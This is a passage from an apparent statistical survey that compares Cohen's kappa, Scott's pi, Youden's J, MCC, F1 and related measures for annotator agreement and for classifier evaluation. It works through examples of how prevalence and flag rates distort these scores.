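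An annotation model has several advantages over a coefficient. It gives each label a probability, so a researcher can send doubtful items to an expert. It allows for an annotator's consistent leaning, so that annotator's labels still contribute information. Labels from someone who picks them without looking at the items have no effect on the result. Passonneau and Carpenter tested the method on word meanings, with up to 25 labels per sentence from online workers. For most sentences the model gave one meaning a probability close to 1, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, and the labels cost less than half as much as conventional ones.

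Later models make different assumptions about annotators. In MACE (Hovy and colleagues, 2013), an annotator either knows the right answer or picks a label out of habit, and the model estimates how often each person does one or the other. Paun, Carpenter and colleagues compared six models on four collections of labels in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (2018). Models that described individual annotators generally did better than those that did not. But models that estimate each person's rates in isolation can overfit, so that their estimates reflect chance patterns in a small number of labels instead of the person's habits. A version of Dawid and Skene's model reduces this risk by pulling each person's estimated rates toward those of the whole group.

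Artstein notes that these methods need many labels for each item, which is practical only for tasks that people can do with little training. It is also unclear whether the results match the work of trained annotators, since there is usually no correct set of labels to compare with. Dawid and Skene's model also assumes that annotators err independently once an item's true category is fixed. If three people always make the same mistakes, the model will estimate that none of them is ever wrong, so, like kappa, it cannot detect shared errors.

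Even unreliable annotators can provide a lot of information, though, if their errors are independent. Lehner used a simpler method of this kind. From the rate at which raters agree, it estimates their accuracy, then the probability of each category for each item, and finally how often a program is right. In simulations with five categories and three raters who were each right 60% of the time, kappa was only 0.25. With 5,000 items, the estimates still clustered tightly around the program's true accuracy, whether that was 10% or 90%. When Lehner made the raters and items unequal and some mistakes more likely than others, the method tended to underestimate the accuracy of good programs. With raters who were right 40% of the time and only 50 items, it hardly worked.

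### Recent surveys of practice

Klie and colleagues examined 591 language datasets in 2024 and found that quality control was inconsistent. Many of the papers reported kappa or a similar coefficient without accounting for rare classes, sample size or the annotators' expertise. James (2026) cites this finding in *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of agreement measures, and writes that researchers still often follow Landis and Koch's scale, although no set of thresholds is generally accepted.

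James recommends publishing a confidence interval with every coefficient. These intervals are often wide. If two annotators agree on 90 out of 100 items and use two labels equally often, kappa is 0.80, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.92, which covers most of the range from "tentative" to excellent.

James also warns that oversimplified or biased instructions can produce high agreement, and that low agreement may reflect an ambiguous sentence. The survey therefore advises researchers to publish evidence of validity as well, such as comparisons with outside references and examples of unclear cases. The advice to name the coefficient precisely is also still needed, since James writes that alpha is equivalent to Cohen's kappa for two annotators with no missing labels, although in that case alpha nearly equals Scott's pi instead.

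Another of the survey's recommendations does not assume that every item has one correct label. People from different countries or backgrounds may disagree for good reasons about questions such as whether a remark is offensive. James suggests that researchers keep the share of annotators who chose each label instead of forcing a single answer. A program can then learn that 60% of annotators found a remark offensive. For such material, a low coefficient may accurately describe public opinion, and nobody can calculate an annotator's accuracy without first deciding whose opinion counts as correct.

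## Kappa as a score for classifiers, and the case against it, to 2021

Researchers in remote sensing make maps from satellite and aerial images, using a program that assigns every point in an image to a class such as forest, water or city. They check a map by comparing a sample of the program's labels with reference labels that they treat as correct. There is usually a right answer to whether a patch of ground is forest, and a surveyor can check it, whereas people may reasonably disagree about whether a remark is offensive. The researchers tabulate the results in a confusion matrix, which they began to summarize with kappa in the early 1980s. Researchers in machine learning later did the same.

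### From photo interpretation to software packages

In a 2020 review, *Explaining the unsuitability of the kappa coefficient*, Foody describes how kappa came to be used as a score for classifiers. One of the first papers, by Congalton and Mead in 1983, used kappa to measure agreement between raters, as Cohen had intended. Another 1983 paper, by Congalton, Oderwald and Mead, used it to measure the accuracy of classified images from the Landsat satellites. Other researchers cited these papers heavily, and the makers of popular image-processing programs added kappa to their products.

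The researchers were trying to avoid a known fault of accuracy. If 2% of the land has changed between two images, a program that labels everything "unchanged" has an accuracy of 98% but a kappa of 0.

Machine learning has the same difficulty with rare classes. Powers (2012), in *The Problem with Kappa*, notes that Ben-David had promoted kappa in 2008 as an alternative to the traditional measures, and that the programs Weka and RapidMiner calculate it along with many other measures. Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, note that kappa is also part of scikit-learn and caret, two widely used packages for Python and R.

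Kappa's defenders have a good reason to prefer it to accuracy. A classifier that ignores its input gets a kappa of 0 on average, whatever share of the items it flags. In *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them*, Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues (2022) call this property a constant baseline and consider it one of the most important a measure can have. Accuracy and F1 lack it. If 10% of items are positive, a program that flags a random 5% of them has an accuracy of 86% and an F1 of about 0.07. A program that flags a random half has an accuracy of 50% and an F1 of about 0.17. Accuracy favors the program that flags less and F1 favors the one that flags more, though neither uses any information about the items and both have a kappa of 0.

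### When one rater is never wrong

The formula for the kappa of two raters who both make mistakes also covers a classifier scored against the truth. The truth takes the place of one rater. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 1, so its J is 1, and its flag rate is the prevalence p. With J and q now standing for the classifier's own Youden's J and flag rate, the formula becomes

kappa = 2p(1 − p) J / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

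The version for two raters holds only if they err independently. Here one of them never errs, so that condition isn't needed and the formula is exact for any two-class confusion matrix. The judge that checked 1,000 items for violations had a prevalence of 8.3%, a flag rate of 19.6% and a J of 0.61, which gives a kappa of 0.38.

As before, kappa is A_o − A_e divided by 1 − A_e. It equals J when half the items are positive or when the classifier flags exactly as many items as are truly positive. Otherwise kappa is J multiplied by a factor that depends on p and q. If positives are the smaller class, the factor is above 1 for a classifier that flags too few items and below 1 for one that flags too many. The judge flags more than twice as many items as it should, so its kappa is well below its J.

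Two hypothetical classifiers show the effect of this factor. Both label the same 1,000 items, of which 100 are positive, and make 50 mistakes. The strict classifier misses 50 positives and raises no false alarms, while the lenient one catches every positive but raises 50 false alarms.

| | Strict classifier | Lenient classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Positives caught | 50 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| False alarms | 0 | 50 |
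| Accuracy (A_o) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Flag rate (q) | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Expected agreement (A_e) | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Kappa | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| J | 0.50 | 0.94 |

Since the classifiers have the same accuracy, their kappas differ only because of the chance term. Scott's pi and Krippendorff's alpha, which pool the classifier's labels with the true ones, are also 0.64 for one classifier and 0.77 for the other.

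For two human raters, expected agreement describes two people who both label at random, each at their own rates. When one set of labels is the correct answers, the 10% of items that are positive is a fact about the items, not a result of guessing, so A_e is the accuracy of a random program with the same flag rate as the classifier. The strict classifier flags 5% of the items, and a program that flagged a random 5% would be right 86% of the time. The lenient classifier flags 15%, and its random counterpart would be right 78% of the time. Kappa therefore compares each classifier with a different baseline, which depends on the classifier's own flag rate.

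The top of the scale has a similar problem. Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain, so it is 9 points out of 14 for the strict classifier and 17 out of 22 for the lenient one. The largest possible gain assumes an accuracy of 100%, but the strict classifier flags 5% of the items when 10% are positive, so its accuracy cannot be higher than the 95% it already has. The flag rate therefore affects the bottom of the scale but not the top.

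J divides the same gain over chance by 2p(1 − p), which is 0.18 here. This gives 0.09/0.18 = 0.50 for the strict classifier and 0.17/0.18 = 0.94 for the lenient one. The divisor is the share of items that a random program with the correct flag rate would get wrong. It depends only on the true labels, so it is the same for every classifier on these items.

The denominator determines how much a miss lowers the score relative to a false alarm. The next table shows how many false alarms a classifier with no misses could raise before its score fell to that of the strict classifier, which has 50 misses.

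| Measure | False alarms equivalent to 50 misses |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50 |
| Kappa | 90 |
| F1 | 100 |
| J | 450 |

The lenient classifier would have a kappa of 0.64 with 90 false alarms, the same as the strict one. With 100, its kappa would be lower, and someone choosing by kappa would take the strict classifier, which misses half the positives. This rate of 50 misses to 90 false alarms follows from the prevalence and the flag rates, not from how serious each kind of mistake is. The rate for J isn't based on seriousness either, since a miss counts as much as nine false alarms only because there are nine negatives for every positive. But it stays the same for all classifiers on the same items, and a user can see what it is and decide whether it suits the task.

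Swapping the truth and the predictions also leaves kappa unchanged. After the swap, the strict classifier's table describes a test on 50 positives and 950 negatives, in which the classifier catches all 50 positives and raises 50 false alarms. Kappa is still 0.64, so a reader who knows only kappa cannot tell whether the classifier missed half the positives or found them all. J would be 0.50 in the first case and 0.95 in the second.

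### Does chance matter when the truth is known?

Foody goes further and argues that correcting for chance is pointless once the true labels are known. An accuracy assessment measures how much of the map is wrong, so a label that is right by luck is as good as any other correct label. Foody cites Türk, who in 2002 suggested treating such labels as a windfall.

This is correct for someone who only wants to use the finished map. A hiker using it to find water does equally well whether the program recognized the lake or guessed correctly. But researchers also test classifiers to find out whether they have learned anything and to choose one for the next image. For those purposes, 98% accuracy from a program that never reports a change is worthless, and researchers need a way to detect this.

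Foody recommends reporting the accuracy for each class, which shows that the program is right about 100% of the unchanged points and none of the changed ones. But a reader who checks whether sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, the total for guessing, is already correcting for chance, as J does in a single number. Chance is therefore relevant even when the truth is known. The objection to kappa is that it estimates the chance level from the classifier's own flag rate and then divides by a quantity that also depends on that rate.

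For researchers who do want to correct for chance, Foody suggests setting expected agreement to 1 divided by the number of classes, as in Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S. This does not help, because S would be 0.90 for both the strict and the lenient classifier, and 0.80 for a program that labeled all 1,000 items negative.

*Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) distinguishes a baseline derived from the confusion matrix from an external one, such as the best simple method available. A program that predicts next year's forest, for example, should beat last year's map, which is harder than beating a random map. On the 1,000 items, the simplest baseline is to label everything negative, which is right 90% of the time. The strict and lenient classifiers each gain 5 of the remaining 10 percentage points, so both score 0.50. This baseline is the same for every classifier, but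 the score is still based on accuracy, so it does not separate misses from false alarms.

Powers calls J informedness and interprets it in terms of guessing. If a program labels some items correctly without guessing, and guesses the rest without regard to their true class, informedness is the share it labels without guessing. Some multiple-choice exams apply the same principle by deducting a fraction of a mark for each wrong answer, so that a student who guesses throughout can expect a total of 0.

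Powers calculated several measures for programs of this kind. In one pair of cases, 80% of the items are positive and the program knows the answer for 15% of them:

| How often a guess is positive | Accuracy | Scott's pi | Kappa | J (informedness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 73% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 20% | 42% | −0.17 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The program distinguishes the classes equally well in both rows, with J at 0.15, but kappa falls by about half when its guesses favor the less common class. Powers concludes that no symmetric version of kappa designed for raters is suitable for classifiers.

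The test is partly circular, because Powers, like Gwet in the simulations of AC1, set up a model in which the preferred measure equals the target by construction. Real classifiers don't usually divide their items into known and guessed. The strict classifier's table is what one would expect from a program that knows half the answers and labels everything else negative, and a J of 0.50 would then be exactly right. The same table could also come from a program that never guesses but has learned too narrow a definition of the positive class. J doesn't depend on the model, though, because it is calculated from the sensitivity and specificity, however the classifier reached its labels.

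Kappa also depends on a model of guessing, as Guggenmoos-Holzmann showed for clinicians who rate the same scans twice. In the same work, Guggenmoos-Holzmann objected to the "chance-corrected" versions of sensitivity and specificity that other statisticians had proposed for measuring accuracy, because their formulas contained no clear idea of what chance was.

The strict classifier, for example, has a sensitivity of 0.50, and a program that flagged 5% of items at random would catch 5% of the positives. Correcting the sensitivity for chance, as kappa does for agreement, would give (0.50 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05) = 0.47, but this assumes that some of the 50 correct flags were lucky. If the classifier flags only items it has recognized, none were lucky and nothing should be deducted. For Guggenmoos-Holzmann, the corrected sensitivity is the share of positives that the rater recognizes with certainty,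 which can't be calculated from a single confusion matrix. A researcher would have to ask the rater to judge the same items again and see which answers changed. This would not work for a program that always gives the same answer to the same input.

The same analysis shows that J stays constant across populations only if the rater treats each kind of case the same way everywhere. Clinicians who know that a disease is common may decide doubtful cases differently from those who know it is rare. In one of Guggenmoos-Holzmann's examples, raters recognize a fixed share of cases and guess the rest in the same proportions as their sure ratings. As the disease goes from very rare to nearly universal, their sensitivity rises from 40% to 70% and their specificity falls from 90% to 78%, so J rises from 0.30 to 0.48. Consistent treatment is a safer assumption for a program that applies a fixed rule to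 one item at a time than for a doctor who knows how common the disease is in the clinic.

### The mapmakers' case

The best-known criticism of kappa in remote sensing is *Death to Kappa* (2011), by Pontius and Millones, who had both used the coefficient. They examined five versions of it, some of which Pontius had devised in 2000, and called them "useless, misleading and/or flawed" for the practical uses they had seen. They objected in particular to using randomness as the baseline.

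They recommended two simpler numbers. Quantity disagreement is the error caused by the map having too much of one class and too little of another. Allocation disagreement is the rest of the error, caused by the map having the right amounts in the wrong places. With two classes, quantity disagreement is the difference between the numbers of false alarms and misses, divided by the number of items. The judge with 133 false alarms and 20 misses in 1,000 items has a quantity disagreement of 11.3% and an allocation disagreement of 4.0%, which add up to its error rate of 15.3%.

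This division is useful to a government that wants to know how much forest it has, because misses and false alarms that cancel out don't change the total. It is less useful to someone looking for a particular class. The strict and the lenient classifier both have a quantity disagreement of 5% and an allocation disagreement of 0. Unless the researcher also reports whether a classifier flags too few or too many cases, a reader can't tell from these two numbers whether it misses half the positives or finds them all.

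Foody examined seven arguments for kappa. Three of them apply equally to simpler measures such as accuracy, which researchers can also calculate for each class, report with a standard error and use to test whether two maps differ. Another claim, that kappa draws on the whole confusion matrix, is untrue for three or more classes, because the formula uses only the diagonal and the row and column totals. Suppose a map labels ten forest points as water, ten water points as city and ten city points as forest. If these mistakes all ran in the opposite direction, the totals and kappa would be the same, though the difference might matter a great deal to a planner.

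A further argument for kappa was that readers can interpret its values using scales such as Landis and Koch's. Foody replies that these scales are arbitrary and ignore prevalence. They also cannot serve as targets. In the 1970s Anderson and colleagues set a target specifically for maps of broad land cover types: 85% accuracy, with the classes mapped about equally well. A client can set such a target before the work starts, but this is hard with kappa because it also depends on how common the classes turn out to be.

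Foody reports that a map with an accuracy of 95% can have a kappa anywhere from −0.026 to 0.900, which covers every grade on Landis and Koch's scale from "poor" to "almost perfect". With 1,000 points, the highest value occurs when 475 points are positive and the map marks all of them as positive, along with 50 negative points. The lowest occurs when 25 points are positive and the map misses all of them and marks 25 negative points as positive.

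The width of this range is not in itself a fault, because any measure that separates useful maps from useless ones can vary while accuracy stays the same. A map that finds none of the positives deserves a low score, as Foody accepts. J varies even more than kappa at the same accuracy, from about −0.05 to 0.95.

Foody's other, more telling example is a map of 1,000 points that finds 40 of the 42 positives and correctly labels 911 of the 958 negatives, so its accuracy, sensitivity and specificity are all about 95%. Its kappa is just under 0.60, which Landis and Koch would call moderate. Foody is a little generous in calling the map very accurate and its score unfairly low, because 47 of its 87 flags are false alarms, and a team sent to inspect the flagged places would waste more than half its trips. Kappa does reflect this problem, but nobody could identify it from the score, because the strict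 classifier has nearly the same kappa, 0.64, and the opposite problem. Its flags are all correct, but it misses half the positives. Sensitivity and precision together would describe both cases correctly.

These criticisms only partly changed practice. Foody cites a survey by Morales-Barquero and colleagues, who found kappa in half of the relevant papers published after *Death to Kappa* (2011). In *A call to interpret disagreement components during classification assessment*, Pontius, Francis and Millones (2025) looked at 200 articles that cited *Death to Kappa*. Half avoided kappa and half reported the components of disagreement, but only a quarter did both.

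Among kappa's critics, Pontius and colleagues consider it unscientific to declare any result acceptable, whereas Foody wants a target that suits the map's purpose. Foody's position seems more practical, since an agency that pays for a map has to decide whether to accept it. Both reject thresholds borrowed from other studies without a reason.

### Kappa and the Matthews correlation coefficient

Many critics of kappa recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). B. W. Matthews introduced it in 1975 to assess predictions of the structure of proteins. It is the ordinary correlation between the true and the predicted labels when positives count as 1 and negatives as 0:

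MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FN)(TP + FP)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

It runs from −1 to 1 and averages 0 for guessing. Powers shows that it is closely related to the other measures. Let g be the share of items that a classifier flags correctly, minus the share that a random program with the same flag rate would flag correctly. For the strict classifier g is 0.05 − 0.005 = 0.045, and for the lenient one it is 0.10 − 0.015 = 0.085. Each measure in the next table is g divided by some quantity. One of them, markedness, is precision plus the share of unflagged items that are negative, minus 1.

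| Measure | What g is divided by | Strict classifier | Lenient classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| J (informedness) | p(1 − p) | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Markedness | q(1 − q) | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| MCC | √[p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)] | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Kappa | The average of p(1 − q) and q(1 − p) | 0.64 | 0.77 |

J measures how well the true class predicts the flag, and markedness measures how well the flag predicts the true class. MCC is their geometric mean, so, like kappa, it depends on the flag rate and stays the same when the truth and the predictions are swapped. In the comparison of misses with false alarms, the figure for MCC is 90, the same as for kappa.

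Delgado and Tibau prove that kappa and MCC are equal when the confusion matrix is symmetric, with any number of classes. A two-class matrix is symmetric when it has as many misses as false alarms. The flag rate then equals the prevalence, so all four measures in the table are equal. For other two-class matrices, kappa is lower than MCC if the classifier does better than guessing. The gap is small. Among classifiers with no false alarms, it is never more than about 0.13, and the two measures always rank those classifiers in the same order.

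Their main objection is that kappa can rise as a classifier gets worse. In a table with one true positive, one true negative, one false alarm and four misses, kappa is −0.21 and MCC is −0.30. If the number of misses grows to 100 and nothing else changes, the classifier is wrong about 98% of the items. MCC then falls to −0.49, as it should, but kappa rises to −0.02.

However, this classifier was worse than guessing to begin with, and so is the classifier in every two-class reversal they report. The formula for kappa shows that this has to be so. In terms of counts, it is

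kappa = 2(TP × TN − FP × FN) / [(TP + FN)(FN + TN) + (TP + FP)(FP + TN)]

Each additional miss raises the denominator and either lowers the numerator or, if there are no false alarms, leaves it unchanged. Kappa therefore falls if the numerator is positive. A larger denominator can bring kappa back toward 0 only if the numerator is negative. A classifier with a negative numerator would improve if all its answers were reversed, and few people need to choose between two such classifiers.

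The class sizes also change in these examples. When the misses grow from four to 100, the number of positive items grows from five to 101, so the two tables cannot come from the same test set. This weakens Delgado and Tibau's argument, because they offer it as a reply to people who say kappa is safe for comparing classifiers on the same items. Gösgens and colleagues prove that with two classes and a fixed set of items, correcting a mistake always raises kappa, unless one set of labels puts everything in a single class.

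Delgado and Tibau found similar reversals with three classes, as one kind of mistake came to account for nearly all the errors. In one series of tables, kappa rose from −0.10 to −0.01 while MCC fell from −0.39 to −0.49. Again, every value is below 0 and the class sizes change.

Gösgens and colleagues show that with three or more classes, MCC, like kappa, does not always rise when a mistake is corrected. Suppose there are nine items, one in class A, seven in class B and one in class C. A classifier correctly labels the A item, the C item and one B item, and labels the other six B items as A. Its MCC is 0.40. If it labels that one B item as A too, it makes one more mistake, but its MCC rises to 0.41. Kappa falls from 0.18 to 0.13, as it should. The classifier does better than guessing here, so this reversal is more serious than the ones Delgado and Tibau found for kappa.

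Their evidence therefore doesn't justify replacing kappa with MCC in general. Gösgens and colleagues have a better argument for MCC when there are two classes. A classifier that gets every item wrong always has an MCC of −1, while its kappa is −1 if the classes are equally common and −0.22 if 10% of the items are positive. This makes MCC tidier, but it matters little for classifiers good enough to use.

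Powers recommends MCC for comparing two sets of labels of equal standing, and informedness for measuring how well a classifier predicts the truth. This makes sense, because a symmetric measure ignores which set of labels is correct. Gösgens and colleagues generally count symmetry as an advantage, though they allow that some applications have reason to treat the two sets differently. Scoring a classifier against known labels is one such application.

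Accuracy has one advantage over J, kappa and MCC when the reference labels may be wrong. The error rate, which is 1 minus accuracy, behaves like a distance, so if a map differs from the reference at 5% of points, and the reference differs from the real landscape at 2%, the map is wrong at between 3% and 7% of points. Gösgens and colleagues prove that no measure can have this property while also giving all guessers the same score and always rising when a mistake is corrected. A researcher who doubts the reference labels therefore has a reason to publish the accuracy, or the whole confusion matrix, as well as J.

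## Known labels and a rare class: why the coefficients fall toward zero

Many researchers choose kappa for classifiers that detect rare things because they expect it to be reliable when classes are unequal in size. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* (2026) compares language models' ratings of chatbot responses to users who show signs of psychosis with the consensus of human raters. The researchers preferred kappa to F1 because it "handles class imbalance in a robust manner". *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026), which is about the errors AI models make with satellite images, says kappa "remains informative even when one class is rare".

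A program that labels everything negative has a kappa of 0, so kappa does reveal its failure. But a useful classifier's kappa can change greatly with prevalence even if the classifier stays the same.

### One classifier at four prevalences

Consider a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, so its J is 0.85. Suppose it labels 10,000 items, of which 1% are positive. It catches 90 of the 100 positives. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 negatives, which makes 495 false alarms and leaves 9,405 items correctly unflagged. The calculation of kappa then goes as follows:

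1. Accuracy is (90 + 9,405) / 10,000 = 0.9495.
2. The classifier flags 585 items, or 5.85%. A program that flagged a random 5.85% would be right on 0.01 × 0.0585 + 0.99 × 0.9415 = 0.9327 of the items.
3. The gain over chance is 0.0168, and the largest possible gain is 1 − 0.9327 = 0.0673.
4. Kappa is 0.0168 / 0.0673 = 0.25.

For Scott's pi, the pooled share of positive labels is (100 + 585) / 20,000 = 0.03425. Expected agreement is 0.03425² + 0.96575² = 0.9338, and pi is 0.24. With 20,000 labels, Krippendorff's alpha equals pi to three decimal places.

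The next table repeats this for other prevalences.

| Prevalence | J | Accuracy | Expected agreement (kappa) | Kappa | Pi | MCC | F1 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.925 | 0.500 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.945 | 0.792 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| 1% | 0.85 | 0.950 | 0.933 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | 0.85 | 0.950 | 0.948 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.035 | 0.02 |

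Accuracy barely changes, but expected agreement rises until it almost equals accuracy. Between the first row and the third, the gain over chance falls from 0.425 to 0.017, a factor of 25. The largest possible gain falls by a factor of only about 7, because the classifier still flags 5% of the negatives however few positives there are. Kappa between two fallible raters falls in the same way when the thing they look for is rare, but here one set of labels is entirely correct.

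Pi falls slightly faster than kappa and is negative below a prevalence of about 0.07%. Its expected agreement is based on the average of the prevalence, which is close to 0, and the flag rate, which is close to 5%. A classifier that finds nine positives in ten can therefore score worse than chance on pi and alpha. Kappa stays above 0 for this classifier because it always has the same sign as J, which is positive here.

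Foody makes a similar comparison using a classifier that correctly labels about 90% of each class. Its kappa is 0.80 at a prevalence of 50% and 0.14 at 1%. A reader who sees these two values reported for two regions cannot tell from them whether one map is worse or its forest is just scarcer.

Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, calls a measure prevalence-invariant if multiplying all the counts for one true class by the same number leaves the measure unchanged. Each row of the table applies such a multiplication to the row before it. Balanced accuracy is prevalence-invariant, but precision, macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the separate classes), kappa and MCC are not. Opitz also collected researchers' reasons for choosing their measures, and many had written little more than that their classes were imbalanced. This reason alone isn't enough to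 choose a measure, because the researcher could want a score that ignores the imbalance or one that reflects its consequences.

### The limit at F1

At 1% and 0.1% kappa and F1 are almost equal. To see why, take the formula for kappa in terms of counts and divide the top and bottom by TN:

kappa = 2(TP − FP × FN/TN) / [(TP + FN)(1 + FN/TN) + (TP + FP)(1 + FP/TN)]

As the number of true negatives (TN) grows while the other three counts stay the same, every fraction with TN in the denominator approaches 0, leaving 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which is F1.

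*F-measure* (Evans, 2025) gives the example of a table with 227 true positives, 81 errors and 192 true negatives, where kappa is 0.675 and F1 is 0.849. Adding true negatives until there are almost 40,000 raises kappa to 0.848 without changing F1.

This limit is useful in radiology, because radiologists report the lesions they see and do not list the healthy places. Carpentier, Combescure and colleagues (2017), in *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments*, studied two radiologists who read full-body scans of 84 children. Both found 173 of the lesions, and only one found each of 76 others. Kappa depends on how many places in a body could have had a lesion. It is 0.789 if there are 17 for each child and 0.815 if there are 95, and it approaches 346/422 = 0.820 as the number grows. Carpentier and colleagues propose using the limit itself. The limit, which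 is 0.80 in Carletta's example, also explains why the kappa for boundaries in conversation rose there when every word ending counted as an item.

MCC has a similar limit as the number of true negatives grows. *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall* (Crall, 2023) proves this for programs that draw boxes around objects in photographs, where nobody can count the boxes a program rightly did not draw. Ecologists already knew the result. When they compared where two meadow flowers grow, they did not want the score to change because someone had added swamps where neither grows.

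Extra negatives raise kappa in these examples, but kappa drops in the table of falling prevalence because 5% of the extra negatives there become false alarms, so FP/TN never shrinks to 0. As prevalence falls, kappa and F1 both go to 0, but the ratio of kappa to F1 approaches J / sensitivity = 0.85 / 0.90, or 94%. F1 counts all 90 of the positives that the classifier catches in every 100. Flagging a random 5% of items would catch 5 in every 100 positives, and kappa in effect counts only the other 85.

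For rare classes, choosing kappa over F1 makes little difference. Both depend on precision, which falls toward 0 as false alarms increasingly outnumber true positives. At a prevalence of 0.1%, precision is 0.018, F1 is just under twice that, and kappa is slightly lower than F1.

The coefficients do not fall toward zero if the classifier makes no false alarms. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 1, kappa is 0.90 at a prevalence of 50%, 0.94 at 10%, and 0.95 at both 1% and 0.1%. Delgado and Tibau prove that without false alarms, kappa and MCC both stay above 0 however many negatives a researcher adds. In this example, kappa approaches 0.947 and MCC approaches 0.949.

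Between these extremes, what matters is how the false positive rate compares with the prevalence. For a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a rare class, kappa is roughly

1.8 / (1.9 + false positive rate / prevalence)

Kappa is about 0.90 if the false positive rate is a tenth of the prevalence, 0.62 if the two are equal, and 0.15 if the false positive rate is ten times the prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.1%, even a classifier with a specificity of 99.9% has a kappa of only 0.62.

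### Two readings of the fall

The fall in kappa is misleading as a measure of the classifier's ability. The classifier's error rates on positives and on negatives are unchanged, yet its kappa drops from "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale when positives are 50% of the items to below "moderate" when they are 1%. The classifier is still useful at 1%, because a team that reviews only the flagged items reads 585 instead of 10,000 and finds 90 of the 100 positives. Collot and colleagues criticize all three coefficients for this, since they can fall toward zero even when a classifier does well on the rare class.

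The fall in the coefficients is informative about the flags. At a prevalence of 1%, 85% of the flagged items are false alarms, so someone who removed every flagged post or counted every flag as a case would make serious mistakes. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) explains that reliability depends on the population because the same amount of error matters more when the patients are nearly all alike. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* also links kappa to weakened odds ratios, so an epidemiologist who used the flags as data would have good reason to worry about a kappa of 0.25.

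Precision shows the same problem more directly. A precision of 0.15 means that 15 of every 100 flags are correct, while a kappa of 0.25 has no such meaning. A classifier that raised no false alarms but found only 14 of the 100 positives would have almost the same kappa, 0.24, although its user could trust the flags and would need to worry about missed positives instead.

The choice of reading matters most when someone has to pick a classifier. Suppose a cautious alternative has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.999:

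| | First classifier | Cautious classifier |
|---|---|---|
| J at any prevalence | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Kappa at 50% | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Kappa at 1% | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Positives found, per 10,000 items at 1% | 90 | 60 |
| False alarms, per 10,000 items at 1% | 495 | 10 |

Foody warns that a change in prevalence can reverse the ranking of two classifiers, as it does here. The first classifier is better by J, and by kappa when the classes are equal in size, but the cautious one is far better by kappa at 1% prevalence. The first finds 30 more positives but raises 485 more false alarms, or about 16 for each additional positive. That is probably worthwhile if the positives are threats of violence, but not if they are spelling mistakes. At this prevalence J counts one miss as equal to 99 false alarms, which many users would find excessive. So ranking the cautious classifier higher, as kappa does, can be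 right, but only if the weight kappa implicitly gives a miss relative to a false alarm happens to suit the task. A user who knows the sensitivity, specificity and prevalence can calculate the additional positives and false alarms directly.

Some researchers respond to this collapse by switching to Gwet's AC1. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) does so for language models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. Relevant documents are sparse, and in the most unbalanced groups of the material, kappa fell toward zero while AC1 did not. At a prevalence of 1%, however, the first classifier has an AC1 of 0.95 and a program that flags nothing has an AC1 of 0.99, so choosing by AC1 would favor the program that never finds a positive.

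### When the class balance changes after testing

Researchers often collect extra positives for a test because a random sample would contain too few. If 10% of the test items are positive but only 1% of the items are positive where the classifier is used, its kappa will fall from 0.74 to 0.25 and its precision from 0.67 to 0.15. Sensitivity and specificity should stay about the same, as long as the extra positives are no easier to recognize than ordinary ones.

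Powers examined a more extreme change, in which the common class in testing becomes the rare class in use. Powers argues that this should roughly halve Cohen's kappa and turn pi negative but leave J unchanged. The program is again modeled as knowing some answers and guessing the rest, but now its guessing rate stays the same while the mix of items changes. For example, a program that knows 15% of the answers might guess "positive" for 80% of the rest on a test where 80% of the items are positive, and keep doing so on material where only 20% are.

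The program's sensitivity is still 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.83 and its specificity is still 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.32, so J remains 0.15. The gain over chance, 2p(1 − p)J, also stays at 0.048, because p(1 − p) is 0.16 whether p is 0.8 or 0.2. Only kappa's denominator changes. Two unrelated sets of labels that are both 80% positive disagree 32% of the time. In use, 20% of the items are positive and the program flags 71% of all items, and unrelated labels with those shares would disagree 63% of the time. Kappa therefore falls from 0.048 / 0.32 = 0.15 to 0.048 / 0.63 = 0.08, the same values as when only the guesses changed.

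Pi again falls to −0.17, because it pools the two shares, 71% and 20%, and expects 50% agreement, while the program is right on only 42% of the items. (Powers's table of results prints 0.10 here, but the other figures in the table give −0.17, which fits the claim that pi changes sign.)

How far the coefficients fall depends on how good the program is:

| Share of answers the program knows (J) | Kappa in the test | Kappa in use | Pi in use |
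|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.15 | 0.08 | −0.17 |
| 85% | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The halving therefore applies only to weak programs at this particular imbalance. If the classes went from 90% positive to 10% positive, the weakest program's kappa would fall to about a quarter of its value in the test.

Powers also derives a limit for pi. Suppose a program labels a share B of the cases correctly without guessing and guesses "positive" for the rest. As the share of positives approaches zero, its accuracy approaches B and Scott's expected agreement approaches (1 + B²) / 2. Pi therefore approaches −(1 − B) / (1 + B), which is below 0 whenever B is below 1. Even when B is 85%, the limit is −0.08.

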